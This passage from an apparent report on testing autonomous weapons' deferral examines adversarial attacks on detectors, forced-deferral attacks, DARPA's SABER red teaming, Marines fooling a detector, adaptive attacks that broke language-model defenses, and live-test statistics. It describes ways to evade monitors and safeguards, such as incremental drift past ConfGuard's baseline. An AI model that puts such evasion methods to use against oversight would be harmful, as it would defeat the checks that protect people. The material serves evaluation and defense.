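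Suppose a drone attacks 40% of the time when it meets one design of decoy transmitter, and 0.5% of the time in all other confusing cases. If that design makes up 1% of the confusing cases in a test, the overall rate of missed deferrals is about 0.9%, which meets a limit of 1%. An enemy with 20 designs, including this one, could put out five copies of each. There is a 92% chance that the drone attacks at least one of the five copies of this design, and the enemy can then stop using the other 19 designs. The drone's failure rate against decoys rises to 40% even though its software hasn't changed. The enemy sets the weights in the weighted sum for enriched tests, so a red team has to look for the largest failure rate in that sum.

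### Confident mistakes and forced deferral

An enemy may want the weapon to be confident when it should defer, so that it hits a school or wastes a missile. An enemy may also want the weapon to defer so often that it is useless (forced deferral). *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrated both kinds of attack on systems that detect unfamiliar inputs. Slight changes to an image could make a detector accept an unfamiliar object, such as a mailbox, or reject a stop sign it should have recognized.

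A red team can also attack the system's confidence score instead of its answer. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) credits Galil and El-Yaniv with the first such attacks, which targeted classifiers that are allowed to refuse to answer. A tester who checks only whether the labels stay correct could miss the change in confidence.

*ConfGuard* (2026) measures forced deferral in a monitor for AI agents that schedule engine maintenance. The monitor passes implausible predictions to human planners. It passed on about 3% of cases with normal data, but 96% when sensor data was altered to trigger it. The altered data did not lead the agents to order any wrong repairs, but the planners had to do nearly all the work.

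Suppose a drone fleet has 200 encounters an hour and two operators to decide the cases it refers to them. If the drones refer about 5% of encounters, the operators have 12 minutes for each case. If an attacker raises that to 96%, they have less than 38 seconds, and their decisions will probably get worse. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) concludes that designers must make the fallback able to handle the system's full load. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied software that divides cases among several experts, and found that an attacker could also alter inputs to send cases to the wrong expert or overload one of them.

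*ConfGuard* points out that forced deferral is "loud", because an operator whose drones all start deferring at once knows that something is wrong. A deferral rate far above normal is evidence of an attack, although nobody has yet tested an alarm based on it. Even if the operator detects the attack, the commander still doesn't have a working weapon.

The commander may then ask engineers to lower the confidence threshold. Chow's rule supports this. If each deferral does ten times as much harm because enemy guns stay in action, the drone's threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.99. Suppose the drone attacks in 2% of confusing cases at the old setting and 10% at the new one. By forcing deferrals, the enemy has then made wrongful attacks five times as likely, even in places where it isn't interfering. The mission logs will also tend to make the change look justified, because they record every needless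 deferral, while a missed deferral may come to light only when someone inspects the wreckage.

Testers should therefore measure both error rates at every threshold a unit can select, while the red team is forcing deferrals. The certificate should state the lowest threshold it covers.

### When the tester knows the defense

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) points out that standard benchmarks for detectors of unfamiliar inputs cover natural changes but neglect deliberate attack. Such attacks change the results greatly. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on small photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels to push familiar images toward rejection and unfamiliar ones toward acceptance. An AUROC of 50% is no better than a coin toss, and 0% means that the detector ranks every pair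 of one familiar and one unfamiliar image the wrong way round.

| Detector | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-MSP | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| PLP | 98.4% | 0.1% |
| ALOE, hardened against attack | 97.8% | 5.0% |
| ATD, hardened against attack | 94.3% | 69.1% |
| RODEO, hardened against attack | 93.2% | 69.5% |

*The familiar images come from CIFAR-10; the figures are averages over several collections of unfamiliar ones.*

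ALOE is the defense proposed in the 2020 work on mailboxes and stop signs. Mirzaei and colleagues say some of their figures are lower than the published ones because they allowed larger changes to the test images and altered all of them, whereas some earlier tests altered only the familiar or only the unfamiliar images. A certifier who reads that a detector is "robust" needs to know which of these tests it passed.

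In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) used a harder test, in which the familiar and unfamiliar photographs came from two similar collections. No earlier detector did better than chance at the same strength of attack. Their method raised the best score from 37.8% to 80.1%. That is progress, but the aircraft detector described earlier scored slightly higher and still accepted more than half of the unfamiliar inputs.

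Hardening one part of a system may leave another part exposed. *HALO* (2025) finds that training a classifier to resist attack does not sufficiently protect its detection of unfamiliar inputs. Test results also depend on the strength and type of attack. The detector in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) coped with several kinds of attack, but its false-positive rate doubled under an intense one. In *Auto-ART* (2026), tests with a single type of disturbance missed a worst case that was 23.5 percentage points worse.

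### How published defenses did on re-testing

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarizes how defenses for image classifiers have fared against attack. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. Athalye and colleagues bypassed seven of nine defenses accepted at one leading conference in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defenses they selected, which dated from 2018 to 2020. The researchers did not choose the defenses at random, so these figures aren't a failure rate for the whole field, but they are a good reason to distrust a developer's own test.

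Defenses for language models have also failed against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defenses against hidden malicious instructions and requests for harmful content, using attacks that could adapt. The attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, though the original tests had mostly reported attacker success rates near zero. Two of the defenses let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Testing an autonomous weapon against a fixed set of decoys on a test range could be just as misleading.

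Results for object detectors, which find and label objects in a picture, are more mixed. One form of attack puts a specially designed patch in the scene. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defenses under the same conditions and found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed one, SAC, while another, PAD, withstood them. It attributes PAD's resistance partly to a complex model that makes attacks hard to optimize. This explanation calls for some caution, because the seven defenses that Athalye and colleagues defeated had also made the attacker's search harder without making the classifier truly robust.

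Most of these attackers had far more access than an enemy would normally have. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, notes in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers have mostly worked in laboratories with complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings, so the results may not carry over to military operations. Dust, distance and a moving camera may spoil an attack that works on a stored image. But an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may gain much of the access these researchers had, and some attacks need no access at all.

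### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) tells how a group of Marines defeated a system for detecting people from DARPA's Squad X program, which aimed to develop software that could sense people approaching a squad. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines spent six days walking in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they had to try to touch the robot without being noticed. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider.

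All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root of DARPA recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

These eight trials weren't independent, since pairs of Marines shared a trick. If they had been, testers could be 95% confident that the evasion rate was above 69%. People also rarely somersault toward a guard post, so the exercise is much better evidence that the system had faults than of how often it would fail. Six more days of Marines walking about would probably not have exposed those faults, but the Marines exposed them in one day of trying to fool the system, without attack software.

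A rule to defer when unsure might not have helped, because the system may not have detected anything to be unsure about. A gun guarding a base would have let all eight through. A drone that holds fire when it detects people near a target would have the same weakness, and might attack a truck with two people under a tarpaulin beside it. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and current detectors might well notice a person disguised as a fir tree. Testers would still need people who are motivated to invent new tricks.

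### DARPA's SABER program

DARPA set up the Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program to test such systems under more realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown". The program aims to build a red team that can serve as a model for others and that combines physical objects, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare.

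In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the program's manager, Bastian (2025), presented bidders with a plan for two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the other it tries to make a drone's reconnaissance or strike missions fail. Each exercise has four experiments, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gives each experiment at least seven days. The red team's access will range from full knowledge of the system to almost none. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation among the partners. That partnership may help the methods reach official testing.

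The red team's score is

*R* = 1 / (θ_P *P* + θ_T *T* + θ_C *C*),

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the scaled time and cost of producing the attack, and the weights θ add up to one. The final experiment's goal is a score 40% above the baseline.

If the weights are equal, *T* and *C* are both 1, and an attack halves the vehicle's speed, the score is 1.2. If the team later prepares the same attack in half the time at half the cost, the score rises 67% to 2, even though the vehicle is no slower than before. The formula is a sensible way to judge a red team's progress, but a certifier would need to see *P*, *T* and *C* separately.

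A test of deferral would also need different measures of performance. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* describes off-road vehicles that become more cautious when they see warning cones or an oddly parked vehicle. A red team scored on speed could do well just by making such a vehicle cautious, without finding out whether it can also be made to drive confidently into a ditch. A strike mission presumably fails whether the drone flies home with its warhead or hits the wrong building, so a weapon program would have to count these outcomes separately.

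DARPA does not appear to have published any results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports February contracts of $3.9 million for BAE Systems and $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Publications need DARPA's approval, so some findings may never be published.

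SABER also excludes generative models, so it doesn't cover vision-language models like the one that chose movements for Yuan and colleagues' robot. Such a robot can be vulnerable to attacks through both its camera and its written instructions. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defense for systems that handle images and text is practical, provable and robust against all the relevant attacks.

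### What a red team can certify

A red team can certify that particular people, with a stated amount of time, access and money, found certain failures. For example, it might report that six named engineers and two former air-defense officers had the drone's full software, 30 days, 40 flights and $200,000, and found three ways to make it attack a bus and one way to make the whole fleet defer. It should also list the computing power they used, the number of attempts, and anything the rules kept them from trying. The report should identify the team members because a team made up only of programmers may never think of a simple physical trick, such as using a cardboard box.

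Evaluators often learn more from how much time and money the easiest successful attack takes than from how many attacks succeed. If an attack takes an afternoon and a $50 decoy, the enemy can probably repeat it all along a front. An attack that takes six months and a stolen copy of the software is less urgent, though it may become easy to repeat once someone has worked it out. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary computers can break it in a day. Evaluators should therefore base the red team's budget on what a capable enemy could spend, even if that is far more than program managers want to spend.

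If the red team finds nothing, the zero-failure rule doesn't apply, just as it doesn't for an automated search. A second team, working separately, can give a rough idea of how much the first one missed, using the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds ten faults and the other finds eight, with four in common. The second team found four of the first team's ten faults, or 40%. If it found the same share of all the faults, there are about 20, of which the two teams together have found 14. The true number is probably higher, since both teams tend to find the easy faults.

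Officials should set a minimum amount of red-team testing before it starts and extend it if new kinds of failure are still turning up near the end. If new failures suddenly stop, the team may only have run out of ideas, so it is worth bringing in new people before ending the tests. The red team should also test the drone after the final repair. If engineers repair it on day 30 and the program certifies it on day 31, nobody has tested the repaired version against an opponent who knows about the repair.

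### Worst-case bounds for defined disturbances

Mathematicians can sometimes do better than a red team by proving that no disturbance of a certain kind and size changes the result. One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and has the classifier vote on them. If a share *p* of the votes goes to one answer, with *p* above one half, no disturbance smaller than

σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

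can change the winner. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. In practice, *p* has to be a cautious estimate from a finite number of votes.

With σ at 0.25 and *p* at 99%, the limit is 0.58. Spread evenly over a one-megapixel grayscale image, that is about a seventh of a brightness level per pixel. The proof holds against any opponent who stays within that limit, but a camouflage net changes the image far more. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the guaranteed limits are typically smaller than changes people can't see.

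A guarantee against confident mistakes can also make it easier for an attacker to force a system to defer. Certified classifiers abstain when they can't guarantee an answer, and *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* shows that someone who tampers with their training can exploit this to make them abstain. It calls for a second guarantee that limits how often an attacker can do this.

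The number of attempts can matter as much as the size of the disturbance. The monitor in *ConfGuard* compares each new prediction of an engine's remaining life with recent predictions it has accepted. When the engine was healthy, a hidden attacker with one attempt could cause a false alarm in at most 4.6% of cases, an exactly calculated limit. An attacker who shifted the predictions a little at a time over repeated attempts succeeded in up to 64%, because each accepted prediction moved the baseline for the next. *ConfGuard* proposes instead comparing predictions with the last state that a person has checked.

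Worst-case bounds are most useful for simple deferral rules. Suppose engineers can show that false satellite signals can't shift a drone's estimated position by more than 200 meters before its other sensors reveal the discrepancy. If the drone breaks off at least 200 meters plus its turning distance from the edge of its permitted area, no false signal within that limit can make it cross the boundary. The red team then tests the limit by trying to shift the estimated position by more than 200 meters before the other sensors reveal the discrepancy.

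## Live trials with crews and operators

In an operational test, ordinary troops use the finished weapon in real weather and over a real radio link, while other troops play the enemy. No other test before a war is as realistic, but weapons with automatic target recognition typically get dozens of live shots at most, and crews aim nearly all of them at valid targets. Live trials therefore give a poor measure of how often a weapon fails to defer, but they can expose problems with the radio, the software and the crew that bench tests miss.

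### From the test plan to the report

Each US military service has its own operational test agency, separate from the office that buys the weapon. For the most important weapons, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the test plan and reports the results to Congress and the defense secretary. Congress created the post in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests.

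A test of the radar-hunting drone might go as follows:

1. The testers write down the missions, weather, terrain and enemy actions to cover. DOT&E checks that the plan is realistic and that there is money to validate any simulation.
2. A readiness review confirms that the drones, the range and the crews are ready.
3. Soldiers from an ordinary unit fly the drones, with only the training and manuals that other units will get.
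4. A second unit plays the enemy, with real radar transmitters, decoys and jammers.
5. A scoring board labels each attack a success, a failure or a "no test", which means that something outside the weapon spoiled the trial.
6. DOT&E writes its own evaluation, which need not agree with the service's.

The drones have to match the ones the factory will deliver. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rules out using data from T-7A training jet prototypes in the jet's final evaluation, because later aircraft differ too much from them. AI adds another reason for this rule, because engineers often compress a model to fit a weapon's small computer. DoD tells testers to consider how compression affects the model's behavior. A classifier that defers on the harvester in the laboratory may not do so after compression.

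Many tests fall short of the plan. DOT&E judged whether testing was adequate in 26 evaluations in fiscal 2025, and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The causes included systems fielded before operational testing, test articles that differed from the fielded weapon, and ranges that could not provide realistic conditions.

### What counts as a failure

The StormBreaker, or Small Diameter Bomb II, shows how much depends on the scoring board. This 250-pound glide bomb can hit moving vehicles in bad weather. In its main mode, it flies toward a position that the aircraft or someone else keeps updating by radio, then finds and identifies the target with its own radar and infrared sensors.

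DOT&E's *SDB II* chapter for fiscal 2019 describes the Air Force's operational test, in which F-15E crews released 59 bombs between June 2018 and May 2019. The board counted 45 successes, 11 failures and three no-tests, a success rate of 80%. DOT&E reclassified two of the failures as no-tests because the bombs had received faulty guidance from ground controllers' equipment that no unit was going to use in the field. This raised the success rate to 83%.

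That is a fair reason, but DOT&E also found that the controllers had several different radio kits, were unfamiliar with them and sent wrong targeting data as a result, and the military had no standard kit to replace them. A unit in combat could make the same mistake. The two shots provide little evidence about whether the bomb works, but they are the sort of evidence the test was meant to produce about whether a unit with the bomb will hit the right vehicle. A program should decide before the trial whether it is scoring the bomb or the unit using it.

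A single score can also hide an attack on the wrong object. DOT&E's *SDB II* chapter for fiscal 2016 reports that the bomb engaged its target and correctly classified it as wheeled or tracked in 15 of 19 developmental flights. Three flights failed, and in one the bomb struck "the secondary target". The fiscal 2018 chapter gives the total as 19 of 22, with three failures, and no longer lists the secondary target separately. A test of deferral should count a bomb that hits a different vehicle separately from one that lands in an empty field.

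### How many live shots testers get

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) flies to a starting point by satellite navigation, then uses its own sensors to locate and identify a ship. In March 2025 the Navy fired seven of them together at a moving target at sea. DOT&E considered this test more realistic and demanding than earlier ones, but described conditions in all the live tests so far as benign. The Navy had already fielded this version in November 2023. An earlier version entered service in 2018 and 2019 after an assessment that had "limited operational realism" and in which multiple hardware and software failures occurred, according to DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*.

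The table compares such numbers with the 299 failure-free trials that support a 1% limit. The last column is based on the generous assumptions that every shot was an independent confusing case and that the weapon deferred correctly every time.

| Weapon and test | Live shots | Lowest limit on missed deferrals they could support |
|---|---|---|
| Naval Strike Missile, fiscal 2021 | 3 | 63% |
| LRASM, March 2025 | 7 | 35% |
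| StormBreaker, operational test, seeker-guided mode | 43 | 6.7% |
| StormBreaker, all tests up to late 2018 | 101 | 2.9% |
| Needed for a 1% limit | 299 | 1% |

*95% confidence.*

The last column greatly overstates the evidence on deferral. In almost all of these shots, the right action was to hit a valid target, so at best they measure needless deferral. The seven LRASM shots are also closer to one trial than to seven, because they shared the same target, sea state and afternoon.

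StormBreaker's developers included jammed satellite navigation, simple deception, and decoy or "confuser" targets meant to strain the bomb's ability to classify vehicles in a series of 31 drops that ended in May 2018. DOT&E reports 25 successes and six failures for the whole series. It gives no separate score for the drops with decoys, which would have been the most useful score for judging deferral.

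Live trials are scarce largely because of their cost. In 2016 the Air Force paid $49 million for 250 StormBreaker glide bombs, or about $196,000 each. At that price, 299 bombs would cost $59 million, and 299 for each of the four kinds of confusing case would cost $234 million, not including aircraft or a range. Unlike a glide bomb, a drone that defers can fly home and go up again the next day, so its trials would be cheaper.

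### False attacks per square kilometer

Designers of wide-area search munitions, which are small flying weapons that scan the ground and attack what they recognize, use a measure that suits live flights better. The false target attack rate is the number of attacks on things that aren't targets per square kilometer searched. If that rate is α and the munition searches an area *A* that contains no real target, the chance of a false attack is about

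1 − e^(−α*A*).

The rate α is the number of objects per square kilometer that the munition could mistake for a target, multiplied by the share of them that it attacks. Suppose it attacks 1% of the trucks and tractors it sees. In a desert with one such vehicle per ten square kilometers, α is 0.001, and a search of 50 square kilometers has a 5% chance of ending in a false attack. The chance rises to 92% for a search of the same size on the edge of a town with five such vehicles per square kilometer.

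To show with 95% confidence that α is below 0.001, testers have to search about 3,000 square kilometers without a false attack, or 60 flights of 50 square kilometers each. Over the desert, those flights would pass about 300 vehicles, so they would provide about as much evidence as 299 live shots. The flights are easier because testers don't have to release any weapons. The sensors and software can search from under an aircraft's wing while a recorder notes each time they would have attacked.

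In a captive flight, an aircraft carries the weapon toward targets with its seeker running but doesn't release it. The StormBreaker program made more than 2,260 such runs in many kinds of terrain and weather, and logged 483 hours without a seeker failure. That record shows that the seeker kept working, but not how often it misidentified what it saw. A program could measure that error rate on the same flights if it put enough tractors among the tanks. Captive flights can't test the final dive or the fallback action, so some live releases remain necessary.

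### Faults that only appear in flight

Seven of the first 31 bombs in StormBreaker's operational test missed, and DOT&E lists causes for five of the misses. One crew made a planning error that stopped the bomb from receiving updates in flight. Another bomb carried the wrong encryption keys, so it also got no updates, and the target never came into its sensors' view. Corrupted updates sent a third bomb to the wrong place. An electrical fault caused a fourth to fly uncontrolled. On the fifth, a protective cover probably struck the glass dome in front of the sensors after popping off. The other two misses were still under investigation at the time.

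A test on recorded images would have caught none of these. Several matter for deferral because even an excellent classifier may never receive data on the object it was meant to classify. A weapon in that position should detect that it has lost its target and take its fallback action. DOT&E scored the shots as misses, which is right for measuring effectiveness. Someone testing deferral would also record what each bomb did after failing to find its target and where it landed.

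A bench test also leaves out timing. Suppose a drone first detects a suspicious vehicle 30 seconds before impact and can break off until five seconds before. If the radio takes two seconds in each direction, the operator has 21 seconds to look at the picture and answer. A delay of eight seconds in each direction leaves nine. Testers can measure that delay only with the real radio, over real hills, while other units are using the same frequencies.

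### The person who has to answer

When a weapon defers by asking an operator for help, the deferral is useful only if the operator responds well. The DoD manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent an unintended outcome. It also calls for measuring operators' mental and physical state. The manual's "response time" is the time the system takes to respond to the user. A test of deferral must also measure the time from the weapon's request to the operator's answer.

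Research on self-driving cars gives some idea of how widely that time varies. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when the car asked them to in a non-emergency. The slowest would have missed the drone's 21-second limit, even though taking the wheel is simpler than deciding whether a blurred shape is a howitzer. But an operator on duty may be more alert than a driver reading a magazine, so a weapon program has to measure its own crews.

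Operators may also accept a machine's suggestion too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, who were given advice from a person or an AI and had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, while those with the least were slightly averse to it. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, but the result is a reason to test with typical soldiers, who will mostly have a little knowledge of AI, rather than with the engineers who built the weapon.

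Frequent requests make over-reliance more likely. The weapon in the earlier example deferred in 575 of 10,000 encounters, and only 80 of the 575 were confusing. Suppose its operator, after days of unnecessary requests, approves every attack. The operator is right 495 times out of 575, or 86% of the time, and would look competent in a report that gave only that figure. But all 80 correct deferrals end in wrongful attacks. So do the 20 confusing encounters in which the weapon did not defer, which brings the total to 100 out of 100, the same as for a weapon that cannot defer.

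Loading a test with confusing cases changes how operators respond to each one, though not how the software does. On the enriched test described earlier, 94% of the weapon's deferrals were warranted, so an operator would soon learn to refuse almost everything and would do very well on the test. The same person might approve almost everything in the field. Crew trials therefore need confusing cases at roughly the rate operators will meet them among the requests. To include 299 warranted requests at the field rate of 14%, the crews would have to answer about 2,150 requests. At one minute each, that would take 36 hours, which many crews could share in a simulator, with a smaller number of live flights to check that they behave the same way outdoors.

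### Testing the weapon, the operator and the link together

A correct deferral can still end in a wrongful attack, because the operator may give the wrong answer or the weapon may attack when no answer comes. Patriot missile crews in 2003, who shot down friendly aircraft that their system had misidentified, are the best-known case of people failing to correct a machine. For a weapon that defers by asking, the chance that a confusing case ends in a wrongful attack is

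*m* + (1 − *m*)[*js* + (1 − *j*)*h*].

Here *m* is the missed-deferral rate, *j* is the chance that the link fails, *s* is the chance that the weapon attacks after getting no answer, and *h* is the chance that an operator who answers will wrongly approve the attack.

Suppose the drone's software fails to defer in 1% of the confusing cases where it should, the link fails 20% of the time, and the operator wrongly approves one in ten of the attacks they review. If the drone holds fire when nobody answers, 8.9% of confusing cases end in wrongful attacks, almost nine times the figure from the software test. If it attacks when nobody answers, the figure is 29%. With the link completely jammed, the figure is 1% under the first rule and 100% under the second. A certificate that gives only the 1% from the software test leaves out failures of the link and the operator.

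The 299 trials for a 1% limit have to test the weapon, the operator and the link together. Multiplying separate results for each part is a poor substitute because the parts can fail together. Smoke that confuses the drone's camera also spoils the operator's picture, and an enemy who places a decoy may well jam the radio at the same time.

Testers should jam the link before the drone sends its request, while it waits, and halfway through the reply. They should also let corrupted messages through, since the StormBreaker bomb's corrupted updates show that a failing link can deliver bad data as well as cut out. In StormBreaker's operational test, crews showed that they could order the bomb to abort an attack in flight. This safeguard is valuable, but it depends on a person's decision and a working radio, so the test is not evidence that a weapon will break off an attack by itself.

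### Why confusing scenes are hard to stage

The most important scenes have people in them, and nobody can fire a live weapon at actors. A tester who wants to know whether a drone recognizes surrender has a few options:

- fly the drone's sensors over actors on a captive flight, with no weapon to release
- send a drone with an inert warhead at heated dummies
- use remote-controlled trucks and boats with dummies aboard

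The captive flight uses realistic people but doesn't include an attack. Dummies make an attack possible, but they don't raise their arms or run. The software may also defer for the wrong reason, because a dummy doesn't look like anything in its training data. It would help to film the dummies and the actors in the same scene beforehand and check that the software rates them alike.

Range safety rules restrict even ordinary test shots. StormBreaker's testers have never released the bomb from as far away as its requirements specify, because it might leave the range, and other safety rules limit the angles and speeds they can use. A target has the most time to change during a long flight, so the distance limit prevents testing in some of the conditions where deferral matters.

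According to DOT&E, the Navy's last two StormBreaker tests from its F/A-18 fighter took nine attempts between November 2023 and April 2025, and only one of the two succeeded. At that pace, 299 tests would take more than 200 years. Bad weather on the range stopped several attempts. Others failed because a bomb stuck to its rack, crews couldn't load the right encryption keys, or two aircraft were on incompatible networks. One attempt would also have lacked permission from the civil aviation authority to use the radio network.

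Weather delays also bias the test evidence. The bomb is designed for bad weather, but testers who wait for clear days will record few of the hazy scenes in which it should most often defer. They should log the conditions they waited out and either exclude them from the certificate or test the bomb in them on captive flights.

### What outside reviewers recommended

Two groups of outside experts studied these problems before the Pentagon wrote its test manual for AI. In 2023, a National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing systems with AI. It recommended that testing continue through development and use, and that a senior officer or official champion it. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, have likewise argued for gathering evidence over a system's whole life. They also recommend instruments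 that record what a system perceives and why it acts, as well as what it does.

The advice about instruments may be more useful for testing deferral. With only 43 shots, a tester needs to learn more from each than whether it hit or missed. If the log shows that the bomb identified a tank with 97% confidence and then rejected a truck beside it at 60%, one flight provides several pieces of evidence. They aren't independent trials, but testers can use them to check whether the simulator correctly predicts both the bomb's confidence and the result.

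### The test office after the 2025 cuts

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people at the time, 82 of them civilians. In his memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), Hegseth blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year.

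The argument about speed has some merit. Former senior defense officials interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts could get weapons into service faster, but warned that they might remove critical independent oversight. DOT&E's leadership has defended a closer merger of contractor, developmental and operational testing, which would avoid repeating expensive shots. Using all of the live shots makes sense when they are this scarce, but testers would still have to keep some confusing scenes hidden from the developers.

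GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the results a year later. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. The remaining staff had more programs than they could handle, some in fields they didn't know. They told GAO that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. According to a letter from Democrats on the armed services committees, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the contractor was the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the Pentagon's raw test data.

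The letter, citing the auditors, says that authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and that the oversight list had 265 programs before the cuts. DOT&E attributes the shorter list to a review that removed some programs and merged others. Both accounts may be right, since an office with a quarter of its posts has a strong reason to look for programs to drop. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from a group that monitors government waste, objects that the memo also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. Such outside expertise is especially important for testing neural networks.

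Autonomous weapons may be especially likely to escape DOT&E's oversight. Many new systems use a fast procurement route called the middle tier of acquisition, and only 15 of about 110 such efforts were on the office's oversight list in February 2026. DOT&E staff told the auditors that the services could use this route to avoid some operational testing. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganization had affected its work.

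The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The Senate committee's defense bill would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adaptive enemies. If both took effect, a much smaller staff would have to judge weapons that are harder to evaluate. Outsiders would also have less information for checking those judgments, because by July 31, 2026, the department had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the lawmakers' letter. StormBreaker's hits and misses had appeared in reports of this kind.

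## What systems in service have shown

A weapon in service encounters situations that no test planner chose. When something goes wrong, investigators sometimes publish what the machine detected, what its crew saw and how long they had to act. The fullest public accounts are more than 20 years old and concern the Patriot, a US Army air-defense system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The best public source of newer cases is driverless taxis, which have to decide every day whether to wait, request help or continue.

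A Patriot battery consists of a radar, launchers and a control station. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each shot, but in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. The automatic mode makes Patriot an operator-supervised weapon, probably of the defensive kind that the 2023 directive exempts from senior review.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

Before dawn on March 23, 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both of the aircraft's crew. Their screen had shown it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, several of which concern how the system and its crew handled uncertainty.

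Patriot's computer recognized missiles partly by their flight path and partly by the lack of a reply to an electronic identity check, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. Its transponder didn't reply, most likely because the transponder's power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started and found it working.

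The battery could also have checked a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio and knew little about what else was in the sky.

According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A short deferral would probably have saved the aircraft, though the same delay would have endangered a crew facing a real missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how people and the system worked together, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The difference matters because a crew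 can radio a neighboring unit in a minute but not in ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably more reliable, since the inquiry had the flight recorder and witness statements, unless the two figures are measured from different moments.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators found that the crew that shot down the jet had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. The crew would therefore have passed a test that scored them on following procedure.

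### A second look that led to a launch

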